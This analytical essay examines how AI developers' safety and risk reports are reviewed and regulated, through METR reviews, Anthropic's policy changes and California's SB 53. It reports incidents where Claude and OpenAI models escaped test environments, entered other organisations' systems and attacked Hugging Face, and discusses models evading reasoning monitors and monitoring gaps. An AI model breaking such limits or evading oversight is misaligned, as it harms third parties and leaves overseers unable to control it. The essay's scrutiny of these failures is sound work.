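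The weakness of the automatic requirement is that it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the model. The dispute over the survey was about how close a model was to being able to automate research. A developer has the strongest interest in a particular answer when the case is borderline, and the policy lets Anthropic settle such cases without outside review unless the Trust steps in.

The rules on who may review are stricter. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and should know how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The ban on a financial stake in Anthropic also covers the individual reviewers and their superiors, and none of them may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.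 Anthropic does not say whether a fee for the review would count as a financial stake. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, it gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to request a review.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report and decided what the company may deploy, so the review can correct the public record but will often come too late to influence the decision. Anthropic intends to work towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may eventually require it. The policy also lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review, which seems to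 rule out the general veto Anthropic held over METR.

When Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, the Trust had not asked for an external review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) listed such a review first among what would settle the doubts the report had raised, and Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time at the latest. METR did review the section on automated research, and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in that area. Its review did not cover the sections on misaligned models or on biological and chemical weapons.

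In the August report, Anthropic described a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a potential early warning. If METR had that threshold in mind, it thought the models had plausibly already met one of the two conditions for an automatic review. Under the policy, only Anthropic's opinion on this counts.

Politicians have begun to treat METR's work as a checkpoint. After an incident in June involving one of its models, Anthropic committed to working with METR on an independent review. Members of the US Congress asked in a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, whether the company would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished.

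### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic also had an internal team review its 2025 sabotage report, in parallel with METR. The team, called Alignment Stress-Testing, looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes the two reviews as a trial of a possible accountability system. Anthropic published both reviews and said that the report's writers largely agreed with them but did not endorse every concern (Anthropic, 2025). It said more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish promptly and leave them visible.

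Employees can see far more than METR can, and they know where to look. The policy requires Anthropic to share the complete risk report with at least 200 employees, partly so that someone can object if the public version leaves out too much. But they work for the company whose argument they are checking, and they may not notice assumptions they share with it.

The August report includes a more unusual internal review, by one of the company's own models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and described the section as candid and largely faithful.

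Claude then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. First, one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into that data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the models were aligned. Claude thought Anthropic could have described it in general terms. Claude also revealed that senior people had argued on both sides about whether to raise the official level of risk. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail.

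These findings were useful, and a reader with only the public text could not have made the finding about the redacted incident. A model can also search years of internal messages much faster than a METR team can ask questions. But the section under review considered whether Anthropic's models secretly have bad aims. If they did, the reviewer might share those aims and have a reason to report favourably. Claude honestly declared a conflict of interest, but declaring the conflict does not reduce it. Anthropic also trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. A favourable review by Claude is therefore weak evidence, though its specific complaints are worth more because a person can check them.

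The redacted incident would be a good case for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's rules for external review require the reviewer to judge whether each redaction strikes a reasonable balance and whether the missing material affects any disagreement with the report. METR did this for the five redactions in March. Without such a review, the public knows that Anthropic withheld something its own model flagged as important, but has no independent opinion on whether it should have.

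### When the outsider writes the assessment

In all these reviews, the developer had already chosen which dangers to discuss and how to divide up the argument. A reviewer can point out a gap, but mostly responds to what the developer wrote. After the October review, METR argued that outsiders should also do their own assessments, which might consider different dangers in different ways.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an attempt at outside review. It covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. According to METR (2026), the companies let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine unpublished evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their secrets METR could reveal in the public report, but they had no editorial control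 over it.

This arrangement gives the outsider control over the question, the tests and the wording, which Anthropic had controlled in its own reports. It also handles redactions better, because METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely on the companies to judge which withheld information matters.

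The companies still decided whether to take part. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the exercise, each company saw a draft about a week before publication and could not block it. A company could have withdrawn at any earlier point, and METR would then have treated it as if it had never participated. This condition probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for a pilot, but it also meant that a company with alarming results could have left without the public finding out. By contrast, METR had been free to tell people that it was reviewing Anthropic's reports.

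## What insiders said and what later events revealed

A reviewer like METR can ask a company's staff about their evidence, but only the staff know what it is like to assess a model when one possible answer would cost their employer a lot of money. A few have described this in public. The events of 2026 then provided a rough check on what Anthropic's documents had claimed.

### The price of crossing a threshold

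Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, explained that month how this had affected the people doing the assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards for those thresholds had to withstand state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to build them in time without stopping or drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have badly damaged the company and, in his opinion, done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track.

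Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call. The admission of pressure is fairly credible because it reflects poorly on the company's past assessments, although it also supported a change that Karnofsky had been urging for a year. His assurance is less credible, because motivated reasoning makes the convenient answer look reasonable to the person giving it. A company can also go wrong without making any unreasonable calls. If it faces ten borderline decisions, with the evidence evenly balanced in each, and settles all ten in its own favour, about five will be wrong even though each is defensible.

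Anthropic once decided against its own convenience, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. So a company can abide by a threshold even when the evidence is unclear. But Anthropic had built those safeguards in time, and nobody knows what it would have decided if complying had required a pause.

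### Taking away the consequence

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It also moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic would try to advance but did not promise to follow alone. The new policy introduced risk reports to replace the case that a model had met a standard. Karnofsky expected these reports to be easier to write honestly, because no conclusion would trigger a penalty that the writers thought excessive.

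The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. GovAI points out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's analysts reasoned that if the company had kept the commitment and then used this exception, it would have had to argue that its model added little to the danger already coming from others. It would have had an incentive to argue this even when it was false. They concluded that it was better for the company to be open about what it would do, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

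The objection to the new arrangement is that a finding without consequences, though easier to state honestly, is also easier to ignore. A pause would have required a sacrifice, so other people would have had reason to believe the warning behind it. GovAI thought a pause might have pushed governments to act, and did not expect the same reaction to a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified deployment anyway. On this view, the pressure Karnofsky described was a sign that the finding mattered, and Anthropic relieved it by making the finding matter less. Its reports could then be candid but have no effect.

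The relief may not last, because investors, customers and legislators read the reports, and any of them could reimpose a consequence that Anthropic has removed. If a legislature restricted every model whose developer rated its risk as high, developers would again have a strong reason to avoid that rating. Version 3.0 therefore protects honesty best when nobody outside Anthropic acts on its reports.

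Karnofsky replied that publication itself has an effect. After Anthropic published a report on the safeguards for Opus 4, employees who discussed changing them often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This restraint is modest and depends on employees who care. Karnofsky acknowledged that nothing in the policy's text forces a company to write a good report.

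Version 3.0 also dropped the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automated research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, if a model reached that threshold, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The timing was awkward because, in the staff survey that METR later criticised, five of the 16 employees had at first said that Opus 4.6 was likely to meet the entry-level standard soon, or already did. Anthropic still used that standard as evidence in its February risk report, but meeting it no longer obliged the company to make the affirmative case. In the company's defence, Karnofsky had begun pressing for a new policy in February 2025,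 a year before the survey results came out.

By August, Anthropic had reworded its thresholds again. Mowshowitz did not object to the new definition for automated research, but worried that the one for novel biological weapons now covered only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, and left out other routes. Mowshowitz now takes such documents "seriously" but not "literally". If a model crossed a threshold in some harmless way, Mowshowitz would expect a leading company to change the threshold, and if a model was plainly dangerous but technically below it, to act as though the model had crossed it. Even this fairly generous prediction leaves outsiders relying on the company's judgement in borderline cases, where thresholds fixed in advance were supposed to replace it. Mowshowitz would let companies loosen their rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher standard when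 the change is a response to a model about to be released.

The August report is an early test of Karnofsky's prediction about honesty, though both he and the critics could cite it as support. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It also retroactively raised one of its February ratings. A company required to pause at "low" would surely have found this harder to write. But Mowshowitz knew of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and the change had no automatic consequence under the policy.

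### What writing the argument does to the writer

Karnofsky blamed the penalty for distorting Anthropic's assessments. Other researchers have considered whether arguing for safety distorts judgement even without a penalty, as Leveson believes it does in engineering.

Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the early proposals for AI safety cases, told a writer who had emailed researchers that most of the value of safety cases would probably come from clearer thinking. He gave the example of a fault too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. An argument might turn one copy of a model hostile, and that copy might then use the same argument to persuade the others. Someone who has to defend the claim "this model is safe" has to explain why this will not happen, a scenario that someone who only reads test results may never think of.

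Ryan Greenblatt shares Leveson's worry. He thinks an AI company would very probably carry on even if nobody could write a good safety case, so its staff would face pressure to make a poor one look good. He prefers risk reports that collect the best arguments on both sides, but concedes that their writers could also play down bad news. He also raises a serious objection to his own proposal. If a developer fails to make a safety case, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, whereas a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger suggests that it may go ahead, even though the evidence may be exactly the same. Greenblatt replies that developers would just write bad safety cases, and that pointing this out would not be enough to stop them.

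Anthropic's first attempt at such a document provides some evidence for both of them. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people at the company. The team had intended to give three independent reasons for confidence: that the model was not capable of serious sabotage, that it was not inclined to attempt any, and that staff would catch it if it tried. The first proved dubious, because an unmonitored model could already do considerable harm. The third needed monitoring that neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had fully built. The team also discovered that two or three of the nine routes to disaster it studied depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. Clymer had hoped the exercise would expose weak assumptions like these.

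But the team did not change its verdict. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) opens with the words "we argue that" and puts the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed, so the verdict may well have been right. Still, an author arguing for a conclusion can find many small faults without ever seriously doubting that conclusion.

All this testimony comes from very few people. Karnofsky and Bowman work for Anthropic and were describing projects they had led. Karnofsky also co-wrote the pilot report under the policy he later criticised. Clymer and Greenblatt had taken public positions on safety cases long before they gave these answers. An employee who thought the company had made an unreasonable decision would have had much more to lose by speaking. Karnofsky also described the old policy's pressures while explaining why he had replaced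 it, and people tend to remember a system's faults more vividly once they have decided to abandon it.

### Earlier assurances and the incidents of 2026

Later events are a better check than memory because nobody at Anthropic chose them to support an argument. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic added a fourth case in a fuller assessment on 9 September. Each test's instructions had told the model it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models were running without the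 safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products.

A month later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described milder cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It judged the impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

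The most telling comparison is with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February. The news site SOFX reported that much of the company's confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones that people had used widely without signs of deliberate misbehaviour. Upstox, another news site, quoted Anthropic's view that the model's ability to recognise tests was not "preventing us from learning about important alignment issues". The fourth incident took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore already had the record of the incident when it published the report, and when METR reviewed the report in March, but nobody found the record until August.

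This does not make the February report false, because its main claim concerned catastrophic sabotage and the January incident did not involve that. The problem was that nobody had looked at the relevant transcripts. The model had not fooled its testers by behaving well under observation, which was the danger Anthropic had been discussing. In the incidents Anthropic examined most closely, the models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise.

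Anthropic's February risk report listed several layers of monitoring, including automated checks on how its staff used its coding tool and reviews of proposed changes to its software. In April the company published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected a passage to make clear that it had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Mowshowitz responded to the August report's reliance on monitoring by saying that Anthropic had failed to notice the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the three July cases. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because that reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the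 systems as simulated.

Rarity explains part of the failure. The three July cases came from six test runs, and Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts to find them. That is a rate of

6 / 141,000 ≈ 0.004%

and someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's figure for how often its monitoring caught that model getting round restrictions: less than 0.01% of responses. Runs and responses are different units, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the July cases show that a percentage that small can leave room for serious events, and a reader needs to know how bad the worst cases were as well as how many there were. They were also much like the fault Clymer had described, too rare for ordinary testing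 to catch.

Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It also admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, which gave readers some warning of the type of problem but not of its severity.

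The August 2026 report contains a similar reversal about training. In 2025, questions from METR had already led Anthropic to withdraw its claim that training put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that this reasoning had leaked into the scoring in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and in smaller shares for five other recent models. The company said it had previously thought it had removed almost every source of the leak, but then found more.

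In nearly all of these corrections, the earlier statement was more reassuring than the later one. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, five in a row on the reassuring side would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This pattern suggests bias but is poor evidence of it, because the corrections are related to one another and accidents expose only underestimates of danger. When a company overestimates a danger, there is no accident to investigate.

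The comparison therefore proves that particular statements about monitoring and testing were wrong or too confident, and that Anthropic overlooked evidence it already had, but not that anyone knew this at the time. It also cannot refute the claim that catastrophe is very unlikely, because several small failures and no catastrophe would be expected if that claim were true. It is of little use for comparing Anthropic with its rivals, because a company that never searched its transcripts would not have found errors to correct.

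Outside scrutiny helped uncover the fourth case, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed that batch. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic itself decided what counted as serious, but METR now has an agreement to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from other periods.

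### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

An error that exaggerates danger is harder to catch, but the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave outsiders a chance to look for one. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and limited access to selected partners. Governments consulted banks about the threat. But by May, some security specialists thought the response was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

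Sceptics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and few people could check what it said. They also thought the model might not be ready. Others replied that a company loses revenue by holding a product back, and that publishing its own embarrassing errors is an odd way to attract customers. Neither side could establish Anthropic's motives, but people could test its claims.

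One of the most quoted figures came from Anthropic's test of whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, in a set-up that lacked some of the browser's defences. The model fully succeeded 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for its predecessor. But nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed, and when Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both rates. Commentators who repeated only the 72% figure made the result look far more general than it was.

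The comparison with rivals was confusing as well. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested a model from OpenAI was just as powerful. On the other hand, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of alarmism over the launch, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, as Wiblin wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

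In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. For the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

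The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a large enough search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

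Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". This counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, though some of the evidence came from Anthropic's own tests and from partners it had chosen. The announcement may still have been partly a sales pitch, since an accurate warning can also sell a product. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in both skills when the public evidence clearly supported only one.

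To find out whether Mythos Preview finds more real flaws than an older model, someone would have to give both the same code and budget, then count the real flaws each found. The closest thing to such a test in Epoch's review involved curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, although those tools may have left little to find.

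## What companies do when the law requires the documents

Until 2026, an American AI developer could weaken or drop a safety document it had published without breaking any law specific to such documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some of the promises that companies had made voluntarily binding. It has already led to two public disputes in its first year over what a company had promised.

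### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They can publish these summaries in a system card. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because a model helped with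 a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped control.

Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. As written, the exemption therefore doesn't protect a sincere but careless author. Motivated reasoning is a harder case, because the author can usually give reasons for each choice.

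Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Companies now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

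Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions later.

### Who has to check, and who can punish

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties, but it does not require an outsider to check anything. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols from 2030. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. A company can still publish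 its report without any official having read it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in 2027, is similar on both points. It does not require developers to hire an independent auditor, though it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can sue over false statements, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois has followed with its own bill, SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that the three states are moving towards a common baseline, and according to the Carnegie report, SB 53 inspired the other two. Illinois could still differ on audits and penalties.

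The European Union asks for more. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the binding AI Act. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified after a reasonable search. Signatories also send the European Commission a fuller report than the public sees. The evaluators do not certify this report, so a developer could still draw a poor conclusion from good outside tests. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests for information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, which would take at least 600 separate violations to reach in California.

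### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office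 would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In May OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes tiers from 1 to 3 for three of them. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it performs like a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning.

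OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 14 September the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards for these models assigned a tier in any of the four categories. The Midas Project put most weight on loss of control because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

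OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices matched specific regulations. It had assessed the models under the older framework and published the results.

For cyberattacks this is a fairly good answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had rated the model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The new framework describes Tier 3 in nearly the same terms, so a reader loses little without the label. But the Midas Project says that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra did report that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to, and that Astra was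 less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. A reader could take the first finding as a sign of Tier 2 and the second as reassurance. OpenAI had published some of the evidence without saying which tier Astra belonged in, which is unusual for a safety document.

No court has ruled on whether this broke the law, and the answer depends on wording. In the framework, OpenAI does not promise to publish a tier for every model. It says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the complaint is weakest there. But OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 separately requires a summary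 of each assessment carried out under the framework. If OpenAI did assess Astra for loss of control in this way, it had to publish a summary, and if it did not, it may have departed from the process it described. OpenAI's best reply is probably that the findings about monitoring were the summary.

The Midas Project is not a neutral accuser, since its founder, Tyler Johnston, had complained in 2025 that OpenAI sent someone to his door with a sweeping demand for documents, according to Fortune (2025). Its motives matter little here, because anyone can compare the framework with the system cards and look for the tiers.

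### The state's lawsuit

The official action that followed centred on a different failure, in which the agents that escaped in July attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, for about two and a half days. In August a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

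The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The allegations remain unproven. If the state wins, a company could face a court order and penalties under general law for misleading safety statements, and SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation would matter less.

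### Why a vague promise is safer

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own rules but largely lets the developer decide how strict they are. Suppose two companies each release a model without outside testing, after one promised such testing for every model and the other promised it "where appropriate". Only the first would clearly have broken the law, so a company lawyer who read both frameworks would advise the first company to adopt the second's wording.

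OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this prediction but doesn't prove it. After the February dispute over its older rulebook, OpenAI put its legal commitments into a separate document with more qualifications, and said the older rulebook was for practices that go beyond the law. But it also had to meet European requirements, and OpenAI (2026) said the new document was meant to explain how its practices matched them. A company might reasonably want one text for regulators and another that its researchers can revise freely. Either way, readers will find the more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

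Candid statements about danger also carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs can quote them against the company. In November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they consider dangerous development. They used the unfair competition law because private parties cannot seek SB 53's penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its opening from the companies' own warnings, including a passage in Anthropic's share offering papers about catastrophic harm.

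Supporters of the law answer that a weak public promise is better than none, because others can enforce it. Johnston conceded that SB 53 sets a low standard, requiring companies only to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it. But before 2026, a company that ignored its plan risked only embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue, and falsely claiming to have followed the plan is a second violation. A developer must also publish any material change to its plan, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public can see when a plan is weakened. The Midas Project could make its case in September only because OpenAI had written down what Tier 2 meant.

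Both arguments are sound. The threat of enforcement makes companies keep the promises they have made, but it also discourages them from making precise ones next time. After a few annual revisions, the frameworks should show which effect is larger. If they get longer but contain fewer testable commitments, the critics will have been right. A legislature could prevent this by writing the minimum content into the law, as California partly did when it required summaries of results whatever a company promises in its framework.

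### New York City's hiring law

An older and smaller law gives a better idea of what companies do over time. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign.

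For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them. The compliance rate would be about 9% if half of the 391 used such a tool, and 90% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell from a missing document whether an employer complied. Economists found the same difficulty with authors who may have no evidence to disclose.

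Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that even-handed. But an employer with a bad result could also easily have avoided the requirement by deciding that its recruiters did not rely on the tool heavily enough for the law to apply.

The city's enforcement did little to settle the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it. The department had waited for complaints and received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

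Most employers in the study made no show of complying with Local Law 144, so it is slightly wrong to describe their response as compliance theatre, as people often do. That term means meeting the form of a requirement without serving its purpose, which better describes the department's review and may describe some of the published audits. Fines were also small, at no more than $1,500 per violation, and hiring software is very different from a frontier model. SB 53 avoids the worst of the problem by using computing power and revenue to determine who must publish, so a developer cannot easily argue that its flagship model falls outside the law. Developers still have discretion within the framework, through phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable".

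### Audit rituals and symbolic compliance

Older research on civil rights law suggests why laws that require documentation can produce so much paper and so little change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, starting with a survey of 346 organisations published in 1992. The law did not clearly define the discrimination it banned, dealt more with procedures than with results, and was weakly enforced. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and other visible structures, which showed commitment whether or not hiring changed. In a later study of 1,024 federal court decisions, Edelman and colleagues found that judges had increasingly come to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the legal standard they had to meet.

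Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described the auditor's side in *The Audit Society* (1997). Inspecting an organisation's actual work is expensive and requires expertise, so auditors tend to inspect its system for controlling the work instead. Organisations then build systems that are easy to inspect. The auditor can honestly report that the controls exist, and everyone feels reassured, though nobody has inspected the work itself. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". Something close to this happened with the Nimrod's safety case, which an adviser signed off without reading the reports.

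SB 53 meets all of Edelman's conditions to some degree. It leaves companies to define acceptable risk, it regulates documents and processes, and only one official can seek its penalties. An official could confirm that a framework covers all ten topics the statute lists without learning anything about a model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks.

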